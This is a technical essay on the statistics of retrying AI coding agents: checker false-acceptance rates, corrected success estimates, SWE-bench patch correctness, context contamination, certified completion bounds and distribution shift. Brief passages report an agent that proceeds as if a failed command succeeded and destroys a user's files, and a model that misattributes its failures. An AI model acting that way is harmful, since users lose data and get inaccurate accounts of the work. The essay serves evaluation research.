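On any task, including an impossible one, each attempt leads to a false acceptance with probability at most f, so the probability of a false acceptance in k attempts is at most kf. To keep this bound at or below 0.1% with 20 attempts, f must be at most 0.005%.

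The argument that false acceptances limit retrying goes back to Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short programs for two sets of coding problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. In one problem, the program had to pick out the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

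For some weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have closed the gap. Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false acceptance a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

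The formula shows why the best budget is so small. If accepting a failed attempt does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if ps is greater than 4(1−p)f. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.1, that requires p to be above 0.296. The loop finishes most easy tasks early, so later attempts go mainly to tasks below this threshold. With more attempts, the share of false acceptances rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models.

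### Correcting a measured success rate

If evaluators know s and f, they can recover p from the acceptance rate. Since a = f + p(s−f),

p = (a−f) / (s−f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' work. People label a sample of attempts as correct or incorrect, and the evaluators count how many of each kind the checker accepts. In the example, the correction gives (0.355 − 0.1)/(0.95 − 0.1) = 0.3.

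The hand-checked sample adds uncertainty of its own. If it contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect attempts, and the main evaluation has n attempts, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ a(1−a)/n + (1−p)² f(1−f)/m₀ + p² s(1−s)/m₁ ] / (s−f)²

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at one task and the checker accepts 355. In a separate hand-checked sample from the same task, the checker accepts 95 of 100 correct attempts and 10 of 100 incorrect ones. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated success probability of (0.355 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.30, with a standard error of 0.031. About two thirds of the variance comes from the hand-checked sample, so even unlimited further attempts by the agent would only reduce the standard error to about 0.026.

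For a guarantee, the evaluator can avoid the normal approximation by combining Clopper–Pearson bounds. The corrected p falls as either f or s rises, so a safe lower bound uses a lower bound on a, an upper bound on f, and the highest possible s, which is 1:

p ≥ (a_L − f_U) / (1 − f_U)

Each of the two bounds gets half of the permitted error. At 95% confidence overall, a_L is 0.325 and f_U is 0.176, so p is at least 0.181. If the evaluator had treated f as exactly 10%, the bound would have been 0.25. Hand-checking 1,000 incorrect attempts instead of 100, with the same acceptance rate, would raise the bound from 0.181 to 0.233.

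In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to test whether a model's failure rate is below a set tolerance. They calculate the failure rate the judge would report if the true rate equalled the tolerance, then make the passing threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge. In their simulations, every practical method performed worse than a test that used the judge's exact error rates.

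*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable if the checker can barely distinguish good work from bad. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the formula divides by 0.1, which magnifies any error in the acceptance rate tenfold.

Evaluators need a new hand-checked sample whenever they change the model. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler and so harder for the tests to catch. Stroebl and colleagues instead measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and found it was higher for weak models. A strong model can have a higher f and still do better on that measure because it makes fewer mistakes. For example, if s = 1 and GPT-4o solved 90% of problems, 97% of its accepted programs would be correct,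 compared with 88% for Vicuna-7B if it solved 10%.

Even with a corrected p, the loop may still stop at a wrong result before the agent produces a right one. The most direct way to bound the rate of correct completion is to run the whole loop on randomly drawn tasks and have people check the results. If the loop returns correct work on 80 of 100 tasks, the 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 72%. This bound already accounts for the checker's mistakes, so it doesn't require estimates of s or f.

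### How often test-passing code is wrong

Much of the evidence on false acceptances comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a code change) for an issue, and the benchmark runs tests on it. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may miss errors in a different one.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also used a language model to write tests to expose differences in behaviour between the agents' patches and the human ones, and found differences in 29.6%. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77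 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% definitely incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

A more aggressive search found more errors. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model write plausible but faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then add tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. One issue required converting a password setting to text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

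The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right and the original ones rejected no correct patches, 37.8% of this agent's patches were wrong and the original tests accepted 16.6 points of them, so f is 16.6/37.8, or about 44%. The share of accepted patches that were wrong is much smaller, 21%, because most of the agent's patches were correct, but that share can't be used as f in the formula.

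Datacurve, a company with its own coding benchmark, estimated both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. VentureBeat reports that the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. At p = 0.3, about 79% of accepted results would be correct. For Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%, which would raise the share of accepted results that are correct to 99.3%. A language model decided which solutions were correct, so its mistakes affect all four rates.

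### What human reviewers accept

Code that passes every test may still be unusable to the people who maintain a project. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

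To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The maintainers objected to some patches because the code didn't work or broke something else, and to others because of poor style. An operator who only needs a bug fixed might count some of the badly styled patches as successes. The agents also could not revise their work after feedback, and METR does not interpret the result as a fundamental limit on their ability.

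METR's adjustment is the correction formula with s = 0.68 and f = 0. Because the 68% comes from only 47 patches, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 81%, and METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. Setting f to zero assumes that maintainers never approve bad work, which is probably too generous. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged contributions by coding agents and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for these as for human contributions to the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to improve software performance. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine had no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the patch worked.

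An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four of which had passed the human developers' tests. None was ready to merge, and METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

Newer benchmarks try to build the maintainers' standards into the checker. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks for which maintainers defined what they would merge. One rule requires the agent's own tests to fail on the original, faulty code, which would have caught the uninformative tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. The best model at the benchmark's release in June 2026 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Stricter rules reduce false acceptances, but fewer attempts count as successes, so a loop that enforces these rules needs a larger budget.

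### Several judges, or a proof

Checking each attempt twice may be an easy way to reduce f. If the loop required two checks to accept, each with s = 0.95 and f = 0.1, and their mistakes were independent, the combined f would be 0.01, and 97% of accepted results would be correct at p = 0.3.

Different checkers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar studied eight language models judging answers to competition mathematics questions. On average, they accepted 51% of wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, at least six of the eight would have accepted the same wrong answer about 15% of the time, but this happened for a third of the wrong answers. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 53% of wrong answers, slightly more than a single judge did. On a set of difficult science questions, however, the same vote reduced false acceptances by a quarter. An operator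 therefore has to measure f for the combined checker rather than multiply the individual checkers' rates.

A sound proof checker is a stronger remedy because it never accepts an invalid proof, so f is zero and every accepted program meets the stated specification. Stroebl and colleagues call this an "oracle verifier" and exempt it from their argument. With f at zero, the chance that the loop has no accepted result after k attempts is (1−ps)^k. A proof checker can still run out of time on correct work, but that only lowers s, and more attempts can make up for it.

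The specification may still not capture the task. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof checker is right to accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. For the intended task, f is the probability that an incorrect program still meets the specification, and the formula for accepted results applies as before.

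Real task descriptions often have such gaps. In an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found that the problem descriptions, merged code and tests do not always match. Developers wrote them for colleagues, often during long discussions that filled in missing details. A proof checker would not remove this problem, because someone would still have to turn the same incomplete description into a formal specification.

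## When one attempt affects the next

The evaluations described so far restore the same starting state before every attempt, but many deployed loops do not. The next attempt may start with a record of the failed one in the model's context (the text it reads before acting), half-finished edits in a folder, or an account the agent has already changed. In such loops, a success rate measured on fresh attempts applies only to the first attempt.

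*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent company Letta, shows how much success rates can differ between fresh attempts and attempts that continue failed work. Letta had a weak model attempt command-line tasks and kept the runs that failed. Five stronger models then tried to finish the tasks from where those runs ended. They solved an average of 26.3% of tasks on the original benchmark and 11.2% when continuing failed runs. Part of the drop comes from selection, because the second set includes only tasks that the weak model failed. But the failed work itself also does harm. When all the models were continuing failed runs, they did best if they inherited only the altered environment, worse if they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record. GPT-5 solved only 20.2% of the tasks from a clean start but ranked first at recovery, so the agent that does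 best from a clean start may not be the best one to retry a failed task.

Some failures cannot be undone. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, lost the user's data and could not repair the damage. After that, no further attempt at the task could succeed. Repeating an action can also cause damage. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that an operation that times out may still have succeeded, so an agent that repeats a timed-out payment might pay twice.

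### Why an average over histories is not a floor

The conditional success rate h_t is the chance that attempt t succeeds, among runs that reach attempt t. An evaluator can estimate it by running the real loop on many tasks and counting how many of the runs that reach attempt t succeed on that attempt. But h_t is an average over all the histories that led to attempt t, while the bound (1−p)^k requires the chance of success to be at least p after every one of those histories.

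Suppose half of all failed first attempts leave the files intact, and each later attempt then succeeds 60% of the time. The other half delete something the task needs, so later attempts never succeed. The second attempt succeeds 30% of the time on average. Among runs that have failed every earlier attempt, the success rate falls to 17% at the third attempt and 8% at the fourth. An operator who assumed that every retry had at least a 30% chance of success would expect at most 0.08% of these runs to be unfinished after 20 retries, but just over half would be.

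A mixture of easy and impossible tasks has the same effect, but when one attempt affects the next, it can happen on a single task that always starts from the same state. Test runs cannot establish a floor on the success probability across all histories of earlier attempts, because a rare, damaging history may not occur in the evaluation. A sample of tasks cannot establish a floor across all tasks for the same reason.

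The averages do support a weaker claim. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(no success in k attempts) = (1−h₁)(1−h₂)…(1−h_k)

This is exact no matter how strongly the attempts affect one another, as long as the evaluator measures each h_t in the loop that the operator will use. It applies to a random run on a random task from the tested population, so it guarantees nothing about a particular task or history.

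### Yang's model of context contamination

Yang (May 2026) gives a simple model of how failures might spoil later attempts. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Once an attempt has failed, its errors stay in the context, and every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability p₁. For the loop to fail, the first attempt must fail and so must each of the k−1 contaminated ones, so

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1−p₀)(1−p₁)^(k−1)

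Yang models an attempt as a chain of T tool calls that must all succeed. A failed attempt raises the error rate per call from ε₀ to ε₁, so the probability that an attempt succeeds falls from p₀ = (1−ε₀)^T to p₁ = (1−ε₁)^T. When T is large, even a small rise in the error rate can greatly reduce this probability.

If the loop cleared the context before each attempt, the probability that all k fail would be (1−p₀)^k. With contamination it is larger by a factor of

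[(1−p₁)/(1−p₀)]^(k−1)

This exceeds 1 whenever p₁ is below p₀ and k is at least 2, so clearing the context always helps under the model. Yang reaches the same conclusion, although the printed proof has the inequality between p₀ and p₁ backwards.

Yang applies the model to a coding agent called Verdent. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the agent solved 76.1% of the tasks with one attempt and 81.2% within three. If every task had the same success probability and the attempts were independent, three attempts would solve 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Setting p₀ = 0.761 and solving the contamination formula for p₁ gives

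p₁ = 1 − √(0.188/0.239) = 0.113

A failure would then cut the chance of success from 76% to 11%. Assuming eight tool calls per attempt, Yang calculates that the error rate per call rises from 3.4% to 23.9%.

Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001. This fit is not evidence for the model, because p₀ is taken directly from one of Verdent's two scores and p₁ is chosen to reproduce the other.

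### Another explanation of the same scores

Impossible tasks explain the scores equally well, with no contamination. Suppose the agent can never solve a share z of the tasks and fails each attempt at the others with probability f, independently. It then solves (1−z)(1−f) of the tasks with one attempt and (1−z)(1−f³) within three. Dividing the second by the first gives 1 + f + f², which must equal 0.812/0.761, so f = 0.063 and z = 0.188. This means 18.8% of the tasks are impossible for this agent, and it solves the rest 93.7% of the time on each attempt.

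The number of attempts needed depends on which explanation is right. If contamination is the cause, either 47 attempts in the same context or five in fresh contexts would bring the remaining failure rate below 0.1%. If 18.8% of the tasks are impossible, no number of attempts would be enough. Yang calculates that clearing the context would let the same three attempts solve 21% more tasks, but it would not help if some tasks are impossible and there is no contamination.

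The published evidence does not settle the question. Yang says the agent kept its earlier context, but Verdent describes "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" without saying whether it did. Fresh attempts can also produce gaps this large, as they did for USEagent and OpenHands, where Yang attributes them to task difficulty. Experienced developers screened all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to make sure they were solvable, which makes 18.8% seem high. But a task that a developer can solve may still be impossible for a particular agent, and tests can reject correct fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

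Running the loop for longer would not settle it either. Suppose that the agent always solves 73.1% of the tasks at the first attempt and has an 11.3% chance on each attempt at the other 26.9%, with no contamination. The share still unfinished after k attempts is

0.269 × 0.887^k = 0.239 × 0.887^(k−1)

which is exactly what Yang's model predicts for every k. The same construction works for any p₀ and p₁ with p₁ below p₀: a share (1−p₀)/(1−p₁) of the tasks has success probability p₁, and the rest always succeed. Completion rates from continued attempts therefore cannot distinguish contamination from differences in difficulty, however many attempts the evaluator records.

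### Comparing fresh and continued retries

To separate the two explanations, the evaluator retries each task that the agent failed on its first attempt twice, once from the state that attempt left and once from a clean start. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, an agent like Verdent would fail about 120 on the first attempt.

| Explanation | Fresh retries that succeed | Continued retries that succeed | Unfinished after 50 continued attempts |
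|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination (p₀ = 0.761, p₁ = 0.113) | about 91 of 120 | about 14 of 120 | 0.07% |
| 18.8% of tasks impossible | about 24 of 120 | about 24 of 120 | 18.8% |

Both causes may operate at once, and the results would then fall somewhere between these rows. A third retry that clears the context but keeps the altered files would show which cause harms later attempts.

Researchers have run similar comparisons, with mixed results. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave nine models six attempts at each of a set of short programming problems. In one condition, the model kept debugging in the same conversation. In the others, the researchers cleared the conversation partway through, without adding attempts. All nine models solved more problems with the later of two restart points, and seven did with the earlier one. The largest gains were from 84.1% to 92.1%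 for one DeepSeek model and from 72.6% to 82.3% for a small Llama model, but several other models gained only one or two problems. The researchers also chose the restart points using results from the same benchmark, which may have exaggerated the gains. Still, the gains are hard to explain by difficulty alone, because the problems and the number of attempts were the same.

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from clearing a failed attempt from the model's context before a retry. In its puzzle game, the player frees boards by moving screws into a few empty holes. A player who fills the last hole without freeing a board has lost the level, but the game does not indicate this. After each of 24 failures by GPT-5.6-Sol, the researchers restarted the level from the same board three times, once with the record of the failed attempt cleared, once with it kept, and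 once with it replaced by the model's own summary. None of the 72 retries completed the level, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before, including some with the record cleared. In all 24 summaries, the model blamed missed clicks or unclear observations and did not propose a different plan. The experiment cannot rule out a small benefit, however, because no successes in 24 retries with a cleared record is compatible with a success rate of up to 12%.

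An agent can get stuck when the loop does not reset the environment. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.6-Sol in 24 positions that were already lost. It restarted the level in only eight of them, and in most cases it treated the rejected moves as missed clicks. When the prompt stated that the position could not be completed, it restarted in 23 of 24. A loop that detects lost positions and resets them can therefore remove one kind of zero-probability history, although the agent still did not complete any of the levels here.

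Clearing the record of a failure can make things worse. Woo and colleagues tested how 13 open models respond to a failed tool call. Some errors cannot be fixed by retrying, and the model should then stop and tell the user. When the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation, Llama models showed a "severe stopping failure", as the paper calls it. Keeping the failed call and adding a new message about it avoided this. The study tested single tool calls rather than whole attempts, but its results count against Yang's advice that clearing the context is "always beneficial". An error message can contain information that the next attempt needs, and then p₁ is higher than p₀.

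### Testing the whole loop

The whole-loop test suggested earlier for imperfect checkers also doesn't require knowing what causes failures. The evaluator runs the complete loop once on each of N random tasks, with the same attempt budget, context handling and environment as in deployment. Attempts within a run may affect one another in any way, because only the results for different tasks have to be independent.

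The Clopper–Pearson method then bounds the completion rate, just as it bounds p for a single task. At 95% confidence, it gives these requirements:

| Completion rate to certify | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of tasks beforehand and cannot add more after seeing a failure.

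The definition of success has to exclude harmful side effects as well as false acceptances. If an agent deletes a customer's records on its second attempt and finishes the task on its third, the run counts as a success unless the definition also requires the records to be intact.

Each task also needs its own copy of the environment. If one run damages files that the next run uses, the results are no longer independent and the bound is invalid. Results are also not independent when an agent carries notes from task to task in deployment. The evaluator would then have to test whole sequences of tasks and count each sequence as one result.

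### Bounding each attempt in turn

The same runs contain more information if the evaluator records which attempt succeeded. Suppose that 200 tasks go through a loop with a budget of three:

| Attempt | Runs that reach it | Successes | Conditional success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 52.3% |
| 2 | 80 | 24 | 30% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 25% | 13.7% |

Each lower bound is a Clopper–Pearson bound that uses a third of the permitted 5% error, so all three hold together with 95% confidence. The chain rule then bounds the residual failure:

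(1−0.523) × (1−0.195) × (1−0.137) = 0.332

The loop therefore finishes at least 66.8% of tasks. Counting whole runs in the same data gives a stronger 95% lower bound of 73.7%, since the loop finished 158 of the 200 tasks. Bounding each attempt separately is weaker because it allows for bad luck at all three attempts at once, and because fewer runs reach the later attempts.

The conditional success rates give a weaker bound but a better diagnosis. They show that the agent does half as well after a failure, and that a third attempt is almost as useful as a second. They also give a valid bound for a budget of one or two attempts without another evaluation. None of this can be learned from the total of 158. But a low success rate at the second attempt is ambiguous in the same way as Verdent's scores, because it could come from contamination or from the easy tasks already having been solved.

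Multiplying per-attempt bounds makes high reliability easy to certify when attempts at one task are independent, but not when one attempt affects the next, because then only failed runs supply data on later attempts. For example, an agent might fail 10% of first attempts and almost never fail a second. To limit the chance that both attempts fail to 0.1%, the evaluator has to show that second attempts fail at most 1% of the time. This takes 299 second attempts without a failure, and producing them takes about 2,990 tasks, about as many as testing the whole loop. The exact requirement is higher, because the two bounds have to share the permitted error.

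### The CP-Agent certificate

*CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain rule to a real agent whose checker makes mistakes. CP-Agent solves programming-contest problems. At each step it writes or repairs a program and tests it, stopping when a program passes. Hidden tests then determine whether that program is correct. A run is active until the agent accepts a program, correct or not.

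Two conditional rates describe each step. Let h_t be the chance that an active run accepts a correct program at step t, and q_t the chance that it accepts a wrong one. From calibration problems, the evaluator computes a lower bound L_t on h_t and an upper bound U_t on q_t, using Clopper–Pearson for each. The theorem states that a new problem from the same source ends in a correct acceptance within k steps with probability at least

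(1−U₁)(1−U₂)…(1−U_k) − (1−L₁)(1−L₂)…(1−L_k)

or zero if this is negative.

The proof first bounds the probability that a run never accepts a wrong program. Of the runs that have not accepted a wrong program before step t, some are still active and accept one at this step with probability q_t. The others have already stopped with a correct program, so they can no longer accept a wrong one. Among all these runs, the chance of a wrong acceptance at step t is therefore at most q_t, which is at most U_t. Multiplying the chances of avoiding a wrong acceptance at each step shows that a run never accepts a wrong program with probability at least the first product.

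An active run stays active only if it accepts neither a correct nor a wrong program, which has probability 1 − h_t − q_t. This is at most 1 − L_t, so the probability that a run is still active after k steps is at most the second product.

A run that never accepts a wrong program has either accepted a correct one or is still active. The probability of a correct acceptance is therefore the probability of never accepting a wrong program minus the probability that the run is still active without having accepted one, and the bounds on these two probabilities give the theorem. The proof uses conditional probabilities throughout, so only the problems have to be independent, and the agent may carry any context or notes from one step to the next.

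Wang and colleagues used 166 calibration problems and a limit of five steps. They specified five versions of the agent in advance and divided a total error of 10% among all the bounds, so that they could choose the best version afterwards. For the full agent, the two products were 79.5% and 54.1%, and the difference between them gives a certified success rate of 25.4%. The basic version, which did no testing of its own, had a certified rate of 3.6%. From the basic version to the full agent, the first product rose by 15.6 percentage points and the second fell by 6.2, so the added tools helped mainly by tightening the bound on wrong acceptances.

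There is some reason to doubt the 79.5%. The formula gives that value if all 166 problems stay active at every step and the agent never accepts a wrong program. But solved problems should leave the active group, which would make the later bounds weaker.

The paper compares the certified 25.4% with an observed success rate of 33.9% within five attempts. The observed rate comes from the ICPC-Eval benchmark, while the calibration problems came from LiveCodeBench Pro. The theorem covers only new problems from the same source, so the comparison does not test it.

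Counting whole runs would again be simpler. Completing 55 of the 166 problems correctly (33%) would be enough to certify a completion rate of at least 25.4% at the same confidence, even after allowing for the choice among five versions.

Part of the weakness comes from the formula, which loses accuracy even when the rates are known exactly. In the earlier example of an imperfect checker, a run accepts correct work with probability 0.285 at each attempt and wrong work with probability 0.07. Ten attempts produce a correct result 79.3% of the time, but the difference of products is 0.93^10 − 0.715^10, or 44.9%. With 16 attempts, the difference falls to 30.8%, while the true rate rises slightly. The first product includes the risk of a wrong acceptance at all k steps for every run, even those that stopped with a correct result at the first step.

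Working backwards from the last attempt avoids this loss. Let V_t be a lower bound on the chance that a run still active at attempt t will end correctly. After the last attempt it is zero, and before that

V_t = L_t + (1 − L_t − U_t) V_(t+1)

The true chance satisfies the same equation with h_t and q_t in place of L_t and U_t. It rises with h_t and falls with q_t, so using L_t and U_t instead cannot raise the result (if L_t + U_t exceeds 1, L_t alone is a valid bound). With the exact rates from the example, V₁ is 79.3% for ten attempts, which matches the true chance.

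### Markov chains fitted to agent traces

Both procedures describe only the loop that the evaluator ran. An operator may also want to know what would happen with a longer time limit or a better search tool. A Markov chain fitted to traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's runs, can estimate this without another evaluation.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, describe a method called TraceToChain. It groups the steps in the traces into a small number of states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and counts how often each state follows each other one. Success and final failure are end states. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities between the working states, and r the list of probabilities of going from each state directly to success. The probability of success within d steps is the entry for the starting state in

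(I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) r

since Q^j gives the probabilities of being in each working state after j steps. To estimate the effect of a new tool, the operator changes the relevant row of Q and repeats the calculation.

These predictions rely on the Markov assumption that the next step depends only on the current state. An agent that has failed once and one that has failed five times may both be in the state "retry", and the chain then gives them the same chance of success. If their real chances differ, the model needs separate states for different numbers of failures. Yang's model accounts for history with only two states, one for a clean context and one for a contaminated context.

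TraceToChain tests the assumption in two ways and accepts the chain only if it passes both tests. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the number of steps in successful runs with the distribution the chain predicts. The Akaike information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters, compares the chain with one whose next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one.

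Both tests are necessary. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of traces from a process that remembers two states. The test on completion times did not reject the simple chain for any of them, but the comparison with the longer memory rejected it for all 15. When the traces came from a true Markov chain, the combined test accepted all 30 sets. On held-out traces from seven simulated agent designs, the fitted chains predicted the success rate within each number of steps to within 5.3 percentage points. All these traces were simulated, and the researchers leave raw traces from real benchmarks to future work.

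Passing both tests is weaker evidence than a confidence bound. A small set of traces may not reveal a poor fit, and the comparison with a two-state memory can miss an effect that builds up over ten failures. The fitting method also adds one to every count, including direct moves to success. If a working state occurs 50 times in the traces and never leads directly to success, a chain with five working states still gives it a 1/57 (1.8%) chance of success per visit. The true chance is zero if the agent reaches that state only after deleting the files it needs.

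## Why the guarantee can fail on deployment tasks

All the bounds so far assume that deployment tasks come from the same distribution as the evaluation tasks, and that the agent is as good at each of them as it was during the evaluation. Distribution shift means that at least one of these assumptions is false.

Suppose a coding agent with a retry loop fails to finish 5% of bug fixes and 40% of new features. In an evaluation with 80% bug fixes and 20% features, its failure rate is 12%. If users ask for features half the time, the rate rises to 22.5%, although the agent is the same. If the task mix stays at 80/20 but a new model version fails on 20% of bug fixes, the rate rises to 24%.

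These problems need different remedies. If only the mix of tasks changes, the evaluation results are still correct for each task, but their weights are wrong. If the agent changes, the results describe an agent that is no longer in use. Different users can cause either problem, since they may ask for different things or make the same task harder by answering the agent's questions less clearly.

### Two bounds for a changed task mix

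Let r(t) be the probability that the loop leaves task t unfinished. Let e(t) be the share of task t in the population that the evaluator sampled, and d(t) its share in deployment. The failure rates are

R_e = Σ e(t) r(t) in evaluation, and R_d = Σ d(t) r(t) in deployment

and the difference between them is

R_d − R_e = Σ [d(t) − e(t)] r(t)

Tasks that have become rarer can only lower this sum, so leaving them out gives an upper bound. For the tasks that have become more common, r(t) is at most 1. The difference is therefore at most the total increase in share among those tasks. This total is the total variation distance between the two distributions, called D below. It equals half the sum of |d(t) − e(t)| over all tasks, because the increases and decreases must balance. It is also the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of tasks. The first bound is

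R_d ≤ R_e + D

In the coding example, the share of features rises by 30 percentage points. If the mix within each type stays the same, D is 0.3 and the bound is 42%, well above the true 22.5%. The bound is this high because it covers the worst case, in which the agent would have finished every bug fix that disappeared and fails every feature that replaced it.

The second bound uses the density ratio, d(t)/e(t), which is the factor by which a task has become more common. If W is the largest density ratio of any task, then

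R_d = Σ e(t) × [d(t)/e(t)] × r(t) ≤ W R_e

Features are 2.5 times as common as before, so this bound is 30%.

When failures are rare, the density-ratio bound, which multiplies the evaluation failure rate by W, is tighter than the total variation bound, which adds D. If more attempts had brought the evaluation failure rate down to 0.1%, the density-ratio bound would be 0.25% and the total variation bound 30.1%. But W is infinite if deployment includes any task that could not have occurred in the evaluation, so only the total variation bound is useful in that case. A new kind of task that makes up a thousandth of deployment adds only 0.001 to D.

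### Why retries do not remove the added distance

Both bounds hold for every attempt budget k. As k grows, R_e may fall, but D stays the same because it depends only on the tasks.

Suppose that every evaluation task has a per-attempt success probability of at least 0.3. Twenty attempts then leave at most 0.08% of them unfinished. If 5% of deployment tasks are of a new kind that the agent cannot do, the deployment failure rate is

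0.05 + 0.95 × (at most 0.0008)

which is between 5% and 5.08%. With a thousand attempts it is still 5%. If the agent had a 10% chance per attempt on the new tasks, 20 attempts would leave only about 12% of them unfinished, and the overall failure rate would be below 0.7%. The evaluation gives no information about which case applies, so the bound has to allow for the worse one.

If every task had a per-attempt success probability of at least p, the guarantee would still hold if the mix of tasks changed, because each task's failure rate after k attempts would be at most (1−p)^k. But a sample of tasks cannot establish that every task meets this floor, especially for kinds of task that were not in the sampled population.

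In the 200-task example, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that ten attempts leave at most 16.5% of tasks unfinished. The bounds for deployment depend on how the tasks change:

| Change in deployment | D | W | Total variation bound | Density-ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 5% of tasks are of a new kind | 0.05 | infinite | 21.5% | none |
| No task is more than 1.25 times as common | at most 0.2 | 1.25 | 36.5% | 20.6% |
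| Tasks like the 24 unsolved ones go from 12% to 24% | 0.12 | 2 | 28.5% | 32.9% |

The third row uses the fact that D is never more than 1 − 1/W. The bound in the second row improves if the other 95% of deployment tasks have the same mix as the evaluation. The failure rate is then at most 0.95 × 16.5% + 5%, or 20.6%. Allowing 100 attempts instead of ten does not lower any of these figures, because lowering the 16.5% requires further testing.

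The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in the selection of evaluation tasks and in the agent's results on them. It still applies in deployment if the operator knows D or W. If the operator has to estimate them, part of the permitted error must be set aside for errors in that estimate.

### Why the distance is hard to bound from data

An operator can collect task descriptions from deployment and compare them with the evaluation tasks. Real requests are almost never identical, so the two samples will have hardly any tasks in common. If the operator estimates the distance between them by counting how often each task occurs in each sample, the estimate will be close to 1 even if nothing has changed.

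An operator can just as easily miss a real difference between the evaluation and deployment distributions. Suppose evaluation draws uniformly from a trillion possible tasks. Deployment might do the same, or it might draw only from a randomly chosen half of those tasks, each twice as often, so that D = 0.5 and W = 2. In either case, 10,000 tasks sampled from each source will almost certainly include no repeats and will be scattered at random over the whole range, so the operator cannot use the task descriptions to tell which case holds. But if deployment uses only half the tasks and that half contains all the agent's failures, the failure rate is twice as high as in evaluation.

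Real shifts usually have more structure than this, which makes them detectable. An operator can train a classifier to tell evaluation tasks from deployment tasks. With equal numbers of each, no classifier can be right more than (1+D)/2 of the time, so one that is right on 60% of fresh tasks shows that D is at least 0.2. The guarantee needs an upper bound on D, which this test can't provide, because a classifier that does no better than chance may have missed the relevant difference.

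Sorting tasks into types has the same limitation. The shares of bug fixes and features are easy to measure, but the distance between the old and new shares is only a lower bound on D. If the bug fixes now come from larger and older programs, the true distance is greater. An upper bound requires an assumption, such as that tasks within each type have not changed, and the operator has to justify it from knowledge of where the tasks come from.

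### When the agent itself has changed

If r′(t) is the new agent's failure probability, changing the agent adds

Σ d(t) [r′(t) − r(t)]

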